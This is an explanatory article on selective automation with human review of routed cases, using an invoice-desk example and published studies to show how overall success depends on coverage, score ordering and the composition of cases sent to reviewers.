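# Reliability of selective automation with human review of routed cases

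## What selective automation is and how its success rate splits in two

In selective automation, a machine processes every case, and the system accepts some of the machine's outputs without human review and sends the remaining cases to a person. Banks use it to process documents, researchers have studied it for medical screening, and firms that deploy AI agents (programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) are now considering it for professional work. Its appeal is that it saves human labour. It is harder to know how often the whole process produces the right result, because that depends on the machine, the people, and which cases reach the people.

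### An invoice desk

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. For each one, software produces an output, which is the proposed amount to pay, and a numerical routing score, s. A higher score should mean that the output is more likely to be correct. Under the routing rule, the payment system accepts the output without review if s is at or above a threshold τ that the company picks; otherwise, the invoice goes to a clerk. The coverage, c, is the share of all invoices accepted without review, and the review share is 1 − c.

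Banks call the accepted stream "straight-through processing". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, built such a rule at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and tested it on public collections of invoices and advertising orders. A success rate means little unless its unit is stated, and theirs is the single field (an invoice number, a date, a total). In DocILE, a collection of real invoices, the 500 documents they tested yielded 5,141 fields, or about ten per document. If each of ten fields were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 60% of invoices would be entirely right. Errors on real documents probably cluster, since one blurred scan can spoil several fields, so the true figure would be higher.

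The word "right" also needs a precise definition. Jin and colleagues count an amount as correct if it is within half a cent of the true value, and an identifier only if it matches exactly, ignoring capitalization, accents and punctuation. The theoretical framework in Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) is stricter, and does not count a correct number as a correct fact if its currency, period or sign is wrong. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI propose a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is fit to deploy. Their criterion can also cover the process, so a correct verdict fails if the agent reached it by a disqualifying shortcut. Both Lonkar's framework and the Scale AI procedure require evaluators to fix the criterion before they see results. Otherwise, a company could change its success rate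 by deciding afterwards whether a one-cent discrepancy counts as an error, without changing anything at the desk. For the invoices here, success means that the amount leaving the desk is the amount the company owes.

### What happens to an invoice that goes to a clerk

A person who receives a routed case may do one of several jobs. The clerk may read the invoice afresh, without reference to the software's answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) models review this way, with the person making their own decision once the machine passes on a case. Or the clerk may check the software's proposed amount against the scan. Lonkar describes a reviewer who receives the predicted value with the patch of the image it came from, and can confirm the value, correct it or escalate it to someone else. The clerk may also give a second opinion, with a supervisor settling any disagreement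 between the clerk's reading and the software's.

There is no reason to expect these kinds of review to have the same success rate. A clerk who reads the invoice afresh cannot simply accept the software's mistake, though she can make her own. A clerk who checks the software's answer may be quicker, but she is more likely to be influenced by it. Review success, written a_h, is the share of routed cases that end in a right result. It covers the whole human path, including any supervisor, and an invoice that nobody ever resolves counts as a failure.

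Lonkar recommends recording which of four things happened at each review: the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted a machine error, needlessly changed a correct output, or escalated a case that remained ambiguous. Needless changes are easy to forget. The software will have read some of the routed invoices correctly, and reviewers can introduce errors into those as well as correct the others.

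Human review is not automatically more reliable than automation. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compares large language models with human reviewers of legal invoices. On the decision to approve or dispute an invoice, experienced lawyers were the best human group, with an F-score of 0.720, but they scored below the weakest model. An F-score combines the share of flagged items that deserved a flag with the share of deserving items that were flagged. On individual line items the lawyers scored 0.429, although the reference answers for those items were unstable. These figures can't be used as a value for a_h, because an F-score is not a success rate and the study did not test human review of routed cases, but they are a good reason not to assume that a_h is 1.

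### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of selective automation goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of naming it. He attached weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system that did best under those weights. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rejection rule and derives a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

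In the rule's simplest form, a machine knows the probability of each character given the image, and it either names the most probable character or rejects the image. If it names the character, its chance of being wrong is one minus that character's probability. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty of ε. The expected penalty for naming the character then equals the chance of being wrong, so the machine should reject exactly when that chance exceeds ε. With ε at 0.1, it names a character only when it is at least 90% sure.

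Chow assumed that these probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually are not, and a survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns that the rule is no longer appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates from data. Much later work therefore treats the predictor and the accept-or-reject function as two separate objects. The pair is called a selective classifier, a term that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) takes from El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) lists other names for the same idea, including "abstention" and "classification with rejection".

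This line of work assigns a penalty to each rejection but does not model what happens to the case afterward. Madras and colleagues addressed this with learning to defer, in which rejected cases go to a decision-maker who is good at some cases and bad at others, and the aim is to make the combined system accurate. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is uncertain and performs poorly on the non-pigmented kind. Under the reject option, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

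The reject option is provably a special case of learning to defer. In learning to defer, each deferred case adds the person's loss on that case, plus any penalty for deferring. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the loss and the penalty add up to a fixed amount per deferral, as in the reject option. A fixed rejection penalty therefore assumes that the human path does equally well on every case it receives.

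### The overall success rate as a weighted average

The overall success rate R is the share of all cases that end in a right result, whichever path they took. Write A for the event that the system accepts a case without review, and W for the event that the case ends in a right result. Every case is either accepted or routed and never both, so the right results fall into two groups that do not overlap:

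P(W) = P(W and A) + P(W and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, each joint probability on the right is a product:

P(W) = P(A) · P(W | A) + P(not A) · P(W | not A)

This is the law of total probability. P(A) is the coverage c. P(W | A) is the accepted-case success a, the share of accepted cases in which the machine's output is right. P(W | not A) is the review success a_h. Hence

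**R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h**

Chatrath and colleagues write every quantity in this formula as a function of the threshold τ. Moving the threshold can change all of them, including review success, because it changes which cases people see.

The formula is an identity, so it holds regardless of how skilled the clerks are, how accurate the scores are, or whether errors are independent. It also holds for acceptance rules that don't rely on a single threshold. For example, in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) accept a machine's label for a clinical note only if the model's confidence is high, the symptoms in the text support the label, and a separate check finds little risk from the language of the note. If the system accepts everything or nothing, one group is empty, its rate is undefined and its term drops out. The identity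 requires the same definition of success for both groups. An office that grades the software by exact match and the clerks by whether a supplier complained cannot combine the two rates into R.

Here is one month at the invoice desk:

| | Invoices | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| Sent to a clerk | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 905 | 95 | 90.5% |

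The formula gives an overall success rate of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.665 + 0.240 = 0.905. The clerks handle only 30% of the invoices but make 60 of the 95 errors. A manager who responds to payment errors by tightening the standard for automatic acceptance is addressing only the other 35.

The clerks received the 300 invoices that the software scored lowest, so it would be unfair to conclude from their lower success rate that they are worse at reading invoices. Suppose the software's own readings of those 300 were right in 120 cases, or 40%. Then the clerks doubled the number of correct results, and the software alone would have read 665 + 120 = 785 of the 1,000 invoices correctly.

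### What follows at once

R is a weighted average of a and a_h, so it lies between them. At the invoice desk, R must fall between 80% and 95%, so it cannot reach a target of 96% unless at least one of those rates rises.

The combination can have a higher success rate than either the software or the clerks would achieve alone. Its rate is limited by the software's rate on the cases it keeps and the clerks' rate on the cases routed to them, which differ from the rates each would achieve on all cases. The software alone gets 78.5% of the 1,000 invoices right, and the clerks alone might get, say, 88%. The combination gets 90.5% because each handles the invoices on which it does relatively well.

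The gain over the software alone has a simple form. Write a_0 for the software's success on all cases and a_m for its success on the routed ones. The same argument as before gives a_0 = c·a + (1 − c)·a_m. Subtract this from the formula for R and the accepted cases cancel:

R − a_0 = (1 − c)·(a_h − a_m)

At the invoice desk, review adds 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.12, which raises the success rate from 78.5% to 90.5%. Review raises the success rate only if people do better than the machine on the cases they receive, regardless of how well either does on other cases.

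A second consequence is that accuracy on accepted cases, the figure developers like to report, leaves out the cases sent to human review. On 5,000 held-out clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi, Ali and colleagues' rule accepted 72.3% of the labels, and 84.4% of those were right. Accepting every label would have given an accuracy of 71.5%, but that figure covers all the notes, so the gap between the two does not measure an improvement. The 27.7% of notes that the rule did not accept still need a clinician's label, and Ali and colleagues leave a trial with clinicians to future work. R could be anywhere from 61.0%, if clinicians labelled none of those notes correctly, to 88.7%, if they labelled all of them correctly.

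From the published numbers, the model's accuracy on the deferred notes works out to (0.715 − 0.723 × 0.844) / 0.277, or about 38%. If clinicians were right on more than 38% of those notes, the system would be more accurate than accepting every model output, and that looks like an easy threshold to meet. For the whole system to reach 84.4%, they would have to be right on 84.4% of the notes that the rule had flagged as doubtful.

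Jin and colleagues also do not measure the outcome of human review. Their best system accepts 49.4% of the fields in DocILE while keeping the error rate among them at or below 10%, and the rest go to review. If the error rate among accepted fields is the full 10%, the overall success rate could be anything from 44% to 95%, depending on how well review works. Lonkar rightly insists that accuracy on accepted cases is meaningless unless coverage is reported with it, but calculating R also requires the success rate of review.

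The machine's accuracy on all cases does not determine R either. Suppose a second program also reads 785 of the 1,000 invoices correctly, but its score is worse at separating correct readings from incorrect ones. It too has 700 invoices accepted, of which 600 are right, and its other 185 correct readings are among the 300 that go to the clerks. If the clerks again get 240 right, R is 84.0%, 6.5 points lower than with the first program. The clerks might well do better on this second pile, since it contains more easy invoices. But even if they got all 300 right, R would be 90.0%, still below the first program's 90.5%. Chatrath and colleagues likewise argue that two AI agents with similar success rates on their own can support quite different levels of reliability once people review part of their work.

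### Error against coverage

The two programs differ in the quality of their scores, which is standardly shown with an error–coverage curve, usually called the risk–coverage curve in the literature. To draw it, we sort the invoices from the highest score to the lowest and accept them one by one from the top. After each one, we plot the share of accepted invoices that are wrong against the share of all invoices accepted so far. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve.

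For the invoice software, the error at full coverage is 21.5% whatever score is used, so every curve ends at the same point. An uninformative score gives a curve that is flat, on average, at 21.5%. A perfect score places all 785 correct readings ahead of all the wrong ones, so the error stays at zero until coverage reaches 78.5% and then rises as 1 − 0.785/c, where c is coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real system's accuracy falls below that of this perfect ordering at each level of coverage. At 70% coverage, the perfect ordering would have every accepted invoice right, while the first program has 95% right, a gap of five points.

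Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. The error rate among accepted cases usually falls too, but Lonkar notes that this isn't guaranteed. If the software misreads one supplier's template every time and always assigns full confidence, those invoices rank highest, and a stricter threshold makes them a larger share of what the system accepts. Jin and colleagues found errors of roughly this sort when they ran each model on the same document five times and used the agreement between readings as a score. The score worked poorly because many mistakes were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value each time.

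People often compare scores by reducing the curve to a single number. One option is the area under the curve, where lower is better, though Chatrath and colleagues caution that this area also reflects how accurate the machine was to begin with. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. For someone running an invoice desk, the most useful number is probably coverage at a fixed error ceiling. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also uses this measure, for identifying molecules from mass spectra.

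Jin and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of score can matter when the readings stay the same. One of their models, Qwen3.6-27B, which takes both images and text, read 51.7% of the DocILE fields correctly under their strict matching rules. They ranked its readings first by the model's stated confidence, then by a fused score that also accounts for the print's legibility, whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar invoices, and whether it passes format and arithmetic checks. The table gives the share of fields the system could accept under three limits on the accepted error. The last row is calculated from Rabanser and Papernot's perfect ordering.

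| Order of the readings | Error ≤ 5% | Error ≤ 10% | Error ≤ 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Fused score of Jin and colleagues | 20.7% | 39.3% | 58.0% |
| Perfect ordering | about 54% | about 57% | about 65% |

The AUROC rose from 0.74 in the first row to 0.91 in the second. Part of the remaining gap to the perfect ordering is deliberate, because the procedure that sets the threshold leaves a statistical margin below each ceiling. The fused score still lets about two in five fields skip review at the 10% ceiling, whereas the model's stated confidence would have left nearly every field to a clerk.

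### Why the order matters and the probability need not

A score is calibrated if it matches the probability of being right, so that 90% of invoices with a score of 0.9 are right. Routing does not need calibrated scores. If every score and the threshold are halved, the same invoices go to the clerks. Rabanser and Papernot prove that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted set, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged at each level of coverage. They also tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one constant, made its confidence much better calibrated but did little to close the gap to the perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced the gap most.

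Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which invoices to check. If every invoice at the desk received a score of 0.785, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 78.5% of the readings are right, but they would not separate the readings more likely to be wrong from the rest.

Confidence scores in working systems can be far from the actual probability of being correct. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a document reader whose average confidence was 0.781, while an audit of its extractions put their accuracy at 1.00. Read as a probability, that score would imply that more than one field in five was wrong. The developers meant the score only to help auditors decide what to look at first, and its low level does no harm for that purpose. This test can't be used to judge whether the score would put errors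 first, because there were no errors.

Calibration matters when someone sets the threshold by treating the score as a probability, as in Chow's rule. A company that knows the true amounts on a set of invoices can instead test different thresholds on them and measure the error each one produces. It needs calibrated probabilities more when some mistakes cost more than others.

### Errors that R treats as equal

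An invoice that is wrong by one cent and an invoice for 1,250.00 that the company pays as 12,500.00 each count as one error in R. Two desks can therefore both report 90.5%, one with 95 trivial discrepancies and the other with 95 serious overpayments. R also does not change when a clerk spends time confirming a reading that was already correct. Jin and colleagues willingly accept this extra work, since they regard an unnecessary review as a small inefficiency and a wrong value approved without review as a financial or compliance failure.

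Lonkar proposes sorting fields into classes before the evaluation, from cosmetic ones to those with legal consequences, and setting a separate maximum error rate for the critical ones. He argues that a weighted score alone is not enough, because many successes on trivial fields can hide a failure on an important one. Chatrath and colleagues also allow for a separate limit on losses in addition to the target for R.

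Lonkar also derives a condition for when review is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the machine's output is right, L the loss from an error, k the cost of a review, and r the probability that the result is still wrong after review. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − q)·L. Reviewing it costs k + r·L. Review is therefore the better choice exactly when

q < 1 − r − k/L

In this example, the clerks at the invoice desk have an error rate, r, of 20%. If an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, the company should send an invoice to a clerk whenever the software is less than 79% likely to be right. If an error costs only twice as much as a review, the cut-off drops to 30%. The company can therefore be right to send one invoice to a clerk and immediately pay another with the same score.

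## Why routed cases are not a random sample

The clerks at the invoice desk got 80% of their invoices right, but they reviewed only the 300 invoices that the software scored lowest. If the company raises the threshold and sends 400 invoices to review, the clerks will receive 100 that the software used to handle alone, and they may not get 80% of the 400 right. Their success rate can change even if every clerk would treat each invoice the same way as before. This change is called the composition effect, and it depends on how human success varies with the routing score.

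### Human success at each score

Let q(s) be the chance that a case with score s ends in a correct result if a person reviews it. The score doesn't determine the result, partly because different cases share a score and partly because people are inconsistent. The same clerk may read a smudged 7 correctly on Monday and take it for a 1 on Friday. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, also treat the human decision as random even when the case is fixed.

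The routing rule sends people every case that scores below τ, so review success is the average of q over those cases and no others:

a_h(τ) = E[ q(S) | S < τ ]

Here S is the score of a randomly drawn case. If scores vary continuously, with density g(s) and a share G(τ) of cases below the threshold, the average is the integral of q(s)·g(s) up to τ, divided by G(τ). Differentiating it gives

a_h′(τ) = (g(τ) / G(τ)) · (q(τ) − a_h(τ))

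The first factor is positive wherever there are cases at the threshold, so the sign depends on the second. Raising the threshold adds the cases at the threshold to those people review, and review success rises if people do better on these than on the cases already routed to them, just as a new grade raises a student's average if it is above that average. If q is the same at every score, the assumption of constant review success is correct. If q rises with the score, every increase in the threshold raises review success.

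All this takes q as fixed while τ moves. That follows from case-level stability, the assumption that each case keeps its own chance of being handled rightly whichever rule routes it. Without that assumption, the change in review success between an old and a new rule has two parts:

change in a_h = [average of q_old over the new cases − average of q_old over the old cases] + [average of (q_new − q_old) over the new cases]

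The first bracket is the composition effect. The second is the behaviour effect, which arises when people handle the same case differently under the new rule. It is zero in the examples below.

### One desk under three rules

Take another month at the invoice desk, in which the 1,000 invoices fall into three groups and the software's score separates the groups cleanly.

| Group | Invoices | Software right | Clerks right, if they receive them |
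|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (high scores) | 600 | 98% (588) | 97% (582) |
| Middling | 300 | 80% (240) | 92% (276) |
| Hard (low scores) | 100 | 40% (40) | 60% (60) |

The company can send the clerks only the hard invoices, add the middling ones, or send them everything.

| Sent to clerks | Coverage c | Accepted-case success a | Review success a_h | Overall success R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 92.0% | 60.0% | 88.8% |
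| Middling and hard | 60% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| All | 0% | none accepted | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Review success runs from 60% to 91.8% with the same clerks, equally skilled and equally careful throughout.

Suppose the company tests its clerks on a random sample of invoices before it automates anything, and finds that they get 91.8% right. It plans to send them only the hard invoices. Putting 91.8% into the formula for R gives 0.9 × 0.920 + 0.1 × 0.918, or 92.0%. The true figure is 88.8%, so the company gets 112 errors a month instead of the expected 80 or so.

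A company can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it currently sends only the hard invoices to clerks, who get 60% of them right, and is considering sending the middling ones too. If it assumes that the clerks will stay at 60%, it predicts an R of 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 82.8%, and concludes that more review would lower R by six points. In fact, R would rise from 88.8% to 92.4%. This mistake is probably harder to discover, because a company that rejects the change never sees the result it would have had.

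### Why 98% against 84% is a false comparison

Under the middle rule, the software is right on 98% of the invoices it keeps and the clerks are right on 84% of theirs. As in the earlier month, the clerks received the harder invoices, so the gap does not show that the software reads invoices better. On the clerks' 400 invoices, the software's own readings were right in 240 + 40 = 280 cases, or 70%, which is 14 points below the clerks. On the 600 easy invoices, the clerks would have done one point worse than the software.

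To compare the software and the reviewers fairly, the company has to score both on the same invoices. The software read the routed invoices before the rule sent them to the reviewers, so the company already has those readings, but it still has to find out the true amounts.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of reviewers. A team that handles only hard invoices and gets 60% right may be just as good as a team in another office that handles every invoice and gets 91.8% right.

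### Three patterns of difficulty

At this desk, the invoices that are hard for the software are also hard for the clerks, but other patterns are possible. In the table below, only the distribution of the clerks' errors over the three groups varies. The software is unchanged, and the clerks would always get 91.8% right if they received every invoice.

| Clerks' success on easy, middling and hard invoices | a_h if only hard go to review | a_h if middling and hard do | R, hard only | R, middling and hard |
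|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 92%, 60%: hard for both | 60.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| 91.8% on each: unrelated | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| 90%, 93%, 99%: hard for the software, easy for people | 99.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.6% |

Review success stays constant only in the second row, where the 92.0% forecast that went wrong above would have been correct. In the third row, review success falls as the company sends more invoices to the clerks, and a manager could easily mistake this for fatigue or carelessness.

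The pattern a desk follows depends largely on why its scores are low. Jin and colleagues' fused score, for example, can be low because of faint print or an unusual layout. Faint print is likely to trouble a clerk too, but an unusual layout may confuse the software and hardly slow down someone who reads invoices all day. Clerks can therefore receive both kinds of case at the same score, and q(s) at that score depends on the mixture. If the company replaces its score with a better one, q(s) changes too, even if the clerks and invoices stay the same.

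The patterns can also differ between groups. Suppose domestic suppliers' invoices follow the first row and foreign suppliers' invoices follow the third. The software is equally accurate on both groups (86.8%), and so are the clerks (91.8%), but under the middle rule the desk gets 92.4% of domestic invoices right and 96.6% of foreign ones. Checking the software and the clerks separately would not reveal this difference. Charusaie and Samadi warn of a related problem, which they attribute to Yule's effect, in which a fair classifier and a fair human together form an unfair system.

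### How far human and machine errors overlap

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied the overlap between human and machine judgments of photographs. They took 1,200 images from 16 everyday categories and distorted each at four levels of noise. They then collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people and ran five image classifiers on the same images. Their statistical model estimates a latent correlation, which measures how closely two raters' underlying evidence for each label moves together once the true label is known. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

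They also show individual images from both extremes. On some, at most one of six people was right and all six had low confidence, while at least four of the five classifiers were right. On others, all six people were right and confident, while at most one classifier was right. So the third pattern occurs for single cases, though it does not describe the whole collection. The correlation of 0.4 comes from images at the lowest noise level. Since noise made both people and classifiers less accurate, a stream that mixed clean and badly distorted images would probably show a higher correlation.

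Later studies found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three language models to pick the genuine abstract from each of 100 pairs in which the other abstract had altered results. The models agreed more with each other than with the experts about which pairs were hard. These models belong to the Llama 2 family, which is several generations old, so the exact degree of overlap may not hold for current systems. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four multimodal models detect synthetic legal evidence. Over 999 images, the correlation between human correctness and any one model's correctness was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. That analysis excludes "unsure" answers, but a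 routing rule would send people many of the images on which a model gives that answer.

A correlation of 0.3 sounds weak, but its consequences for review can be large. Write p for the machine's accuracy, h for people's accuracy and r for the correlation between the two records of right and wrong answers. The definition of a correlation then gives

P(people right | machine wrong) = h − r · √(h(1 − h)) · √(p / (1 − p))

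If people and the machine are each right 80% of the time and the correlation between their correctness, r, is 0.3, people are right on 56% of the cases the machine gets wrong and on 86% of those it gets right. At the invoice desk, if errors within each of the three groups are independent, the correlation between the clerks' correctness and the software's is only about 0.20, yet review success ranges from 60% to 91.8%. A low correlation helps when combining two opinions on every case, as Steyvers and Yáñez aimed to do, but it does not justify assuming that review success is constant.

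Some studies come closer to q(s) by comparing people's performance on cases where a machine is sure and cases where it is not. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a language model judges which of two chatbot answers is better and abstains when its confidence is too low. Three to five annotators also judged each comparison. With the threshold set for 90% agreement with people, an average of 90.2% of annotators shared the majority view on the comparisons the model kept, and 81.5% did where it abstained. Because there are only two possible labels, the share of annotators who are right on a comparison can't exceed the share in the majority. Individual annotators could therefore be right at most 81.5% of the time on the abstained cases.

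*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which tests four models on French essays, reports a similar drop among human raters. The raters agreed exactly on 78% of the essays where all four models gave the right proficiency level, and on 63% of those where all four were wrong. Two raters who disagree can't both be right, so their average accuracy is at most 89% in the first group and 81.5% in the second. Nine raters marked more than 90% of the essays in both groups, so the gap is unlikely to come from different people doing the marking.

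In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), human annotators were confident about 79 of 100 samples and unsure about the other 21. GPT-5.2 made three errors on the first group and six on the second, so two-thirds of its errors fell on about a fifth of the samples. For the other four models with published counts, that share was between 47% and 71%. The sample is small, and an error here means disagreement with the human consensus, which is itself shaky on samples that puzzled the annotators. Still, a company that routed exactly the model's errors would be giving reviewers many cases that people are unsure about too.

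*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found no relation between the choices of four models and those of people, with ten participants making a two-way choice for each image. Even on images where all ten participants agreed, the models matched them only 45% to 55% of the time, no better than chance. This can't be the case in a working review system. If people are right 90% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of two-way choices. Agreement at the level of chance suggests that the models were not doing the participants' task at all, so we can learn little from this result about a machine that is good enough to automate part of the work.

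None of these results directly measures q(s) for reviewers in a running system. They mostly suggest a mild form of the first pattern, in which people do worse on cases that are hard for the machine, but their performance drops much less than a second machine's would. A company without its own evidence should expect its reviewers to succeed less often on a small, low-scoring set of cases than they do on average.

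### When the second stage fails on the same cases

The same difficulty arises in cascades, where a small model handles the inputs on which its confidence is high and passes the others to a larger model. The second stage is a machine, so its behaviour can't change with the routing, and only the composition effect remains. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for two models. It passes an input on exactly when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for using the second model. A rule based on the first model's confidence leaves out the second model's chance of being right.

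Such a rule is nevertheless optimal if the second model has the same error probability on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove that it is optimal under a weaker condition, that ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. The invoice desk meets only the weaker condition. Clerks add 20 points on hard invoices and 12 on middling ones, and they lose one point on easy ones, so the lowest scores mark the invoices where review helps most. If the clerks were right on only 45% of the hard invoices, they would add just 5 points there, and a company that could afford only 100 reviews should use them on middling invoices. The composition effect therefore makes review success hard to predict without necessarily making the routing rule bad.

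Jitkrittum and colleagues tested two settings in which confidence-based routing sends the second model cases it handles badly. In the first, the second model was trained on pictures of dogs and only a few per cent of the other training images, but it was also sent pictures of other things. In the second, up to 25 of the 100 image classes had randomly assigned labels in the training data. The first model was unsure about those classes, so they were routed to a second model that did equally poorly on them. A small additional network, trained on past results to predict when the second model was likely to help, gave better accuracy than confidence-based routing over a wide range of routing shares, though it overfitted its training data in one variant of the dog experiment.

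An invoice with its total torn off is like a randomly labelled picture. The software gives it a very low score, and a clerk who sees only the same scan can do no better. But people can look for information missing from the input, for example by phoning the supplier, while the second model in these cascades had only the image. This is one reason to check whether the result holds for human review before applying it there.

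*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a large and unusually clear example of the composition effect. In one experiment, a system classifies small, noisy pictures into ten classes and may consult one of three experts. The experts are partly simulated. Each one answers by drawing at random from labels that real people gave the picture in an earlier project, with noise added so that each expert is knowledgeable on only four of the classes. A rule learned from experience determines when to consult an expert and which one to choose. The baseline rule uses the machine's answer if its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks an expert at random.

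| | Success on all pictures | On pictures sent by the learned rule | On pictures sent by the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 44.5% | 72.5% | 42.3% |
| Expert 2 | 44.3% | 79.7% | 34.5% |
| Expert 3 | 43.2% | 57.6% | 42.9% |

The experts were simulated and could not become more careful or more tired, so the whole difference between the last two columns comes from which pictures each expert received. The size of that difference reflects the artificial gaps in the experts' knowledge, and real reviewers will rarely be that uneven. Expert 2 does about ten points worse on pictures routed by the confidence rule than on random pictures, presumably because the machine often had low confidence on classes outside the four that expert knows.

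The published shares and rates also imply a review success rate of about 68% for the learned rule and 40% for the confidence rule. Overall accuracy differed by less than four points, at 65.2% for the learned rule and 61.5% for the confidence rule. The gap is smaller because the confidence rule sent only about 55% of the pictures to an expert, and the machine was right on about 88% of the rest, while the learned rule sent about 95% to an expert. Someone who saw only the review success rates would greatly overestimate the learned rule's advantage.

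### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

If the reviewer checks the machine's answer instead of starting afresh, review success splits further. Write m for the machine's success on the routed cases, which was a_m in the earlier formula for the gain from review. Let k, the keep rate, be the share of its right outputs there that are still right after review, and let f, the repair rate, be the share of wrong outputs that review puts right. Every routed case starts with either a right or a wrong output, so

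a_h = m·k + (1 − m)·f

Suppose a clerk keeps 98% of the software's correct readings and fixes 70% of its wrong ones. If the software was right on 40% of the routed invoices, review success is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.70, or about 0.81. If the company raises the threshold so that more invoices are routed, and the software was right on 70% of them, review success is about 0.90. The rate is higher because a larger share of the routed readings were already correct, not because the clerk got better at finding errors.

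It would be wrong to conclude that review has become more useful per invoice. The gain per routed case is still review success minus m:

a_h − m = (1 − m)·f − m·(1 − k)

The first term is the benefit of repairs and the second is the damage from needless changes. Review adds about 41 correct results per hundred invoices at m = 0.4, and about 20 at m = 0.7. Between these two values, review success rises by eight points, but the benefit of each review falls by about half. The benefit reaches zero when m = f / (f + 1 − k), which is 97.2% for this clerk. Above that point her needless changes outnumber her repairs, and the company would do better to keep the software's readings.

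The split helps with prediction because k and f may be steadier than a_h, but they are not necessarily constant. With the same k and f, the formula predicts review success of 97.4% on easy invoices, 92.4% on middling ones and 81.2% on hard ones. The first two are very close to the clerks' rates of 97% and 92% in the table of three groups, but the prediction for hard invoices is far above the clerks' 60%. With k still at 0.98, the repair rate on hard invoices would have to be only about 35% to match that figure. So review success can fall when a company routes only its hardest cases, both because more of the machine's outputs need repair and because each error may be harder to repair. A clerk's repair rate can also shift because she comes to trust the software more, but that is a behaviour effect.

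The formula also holds for a reviewer who never sees the machine's answer. In that case k and f only describe how the reviewer's errors overlap with the machine's. If the errors are independent, k equals f and review success does not depend on m. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, k is 0.86 and f is 0.56. The gap is usually larger for a reviewer who checks the machine's answer, because leaving a right answer alone is easier than finding the error in a wrong one. Her review success therefore depends more on which cases the rule sends her.

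### The spectrum effect in diagnostic testing

Medicine has long had a version of the same problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, argued that a test can perform very well in early studies and less well later because the patients are different. Early studies often compare people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly healthy, while doctors use the test on patients whose condition is in doubt.

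If a test detects 90% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones, it will detect 82% of all tumours in a hospital study where 80% are advanced, but only 58% in a clinic where 80% are early. The test is the same in both places, as the clerks were under all three rules at the invoice desk. A test's sensitivity is an average over the tumours in a particular group of patients, just as review success is an average over the cases below a particular threshold.

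The remedy is also similar. A hospital can report sensitivity separately for early and advanced tumours, then weight the figures by the mix of patients it expects. A company can estimate reviewers' success rate within bands of the routing score, then weight the estimates by the number of cases a proposed threshold would send to review from each band. Reweighting is in one respect more urgent for selective automation, because a clinic's mix of patients tends to change slowly, whereas a company can change its reviewers' mix of cases immediately by moving a threshold.

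The calculation requires human results from every band that the new rule would route. If a desk has only ever sent its hard invoices to clerks, its records don't include human results for middling ones, and so lack the 92% that would have made the middle rule attractive. Chatrath and colleagues point out that accept-or-escalate rules can be compared by replaying saved runs of the agent. A saved run contains the machine's answer under any threshold, but it contains a human result only if somebody has reviewed the case. That result carries over to a new rule only under case-level stability.

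## How routing changes the way reviewers work

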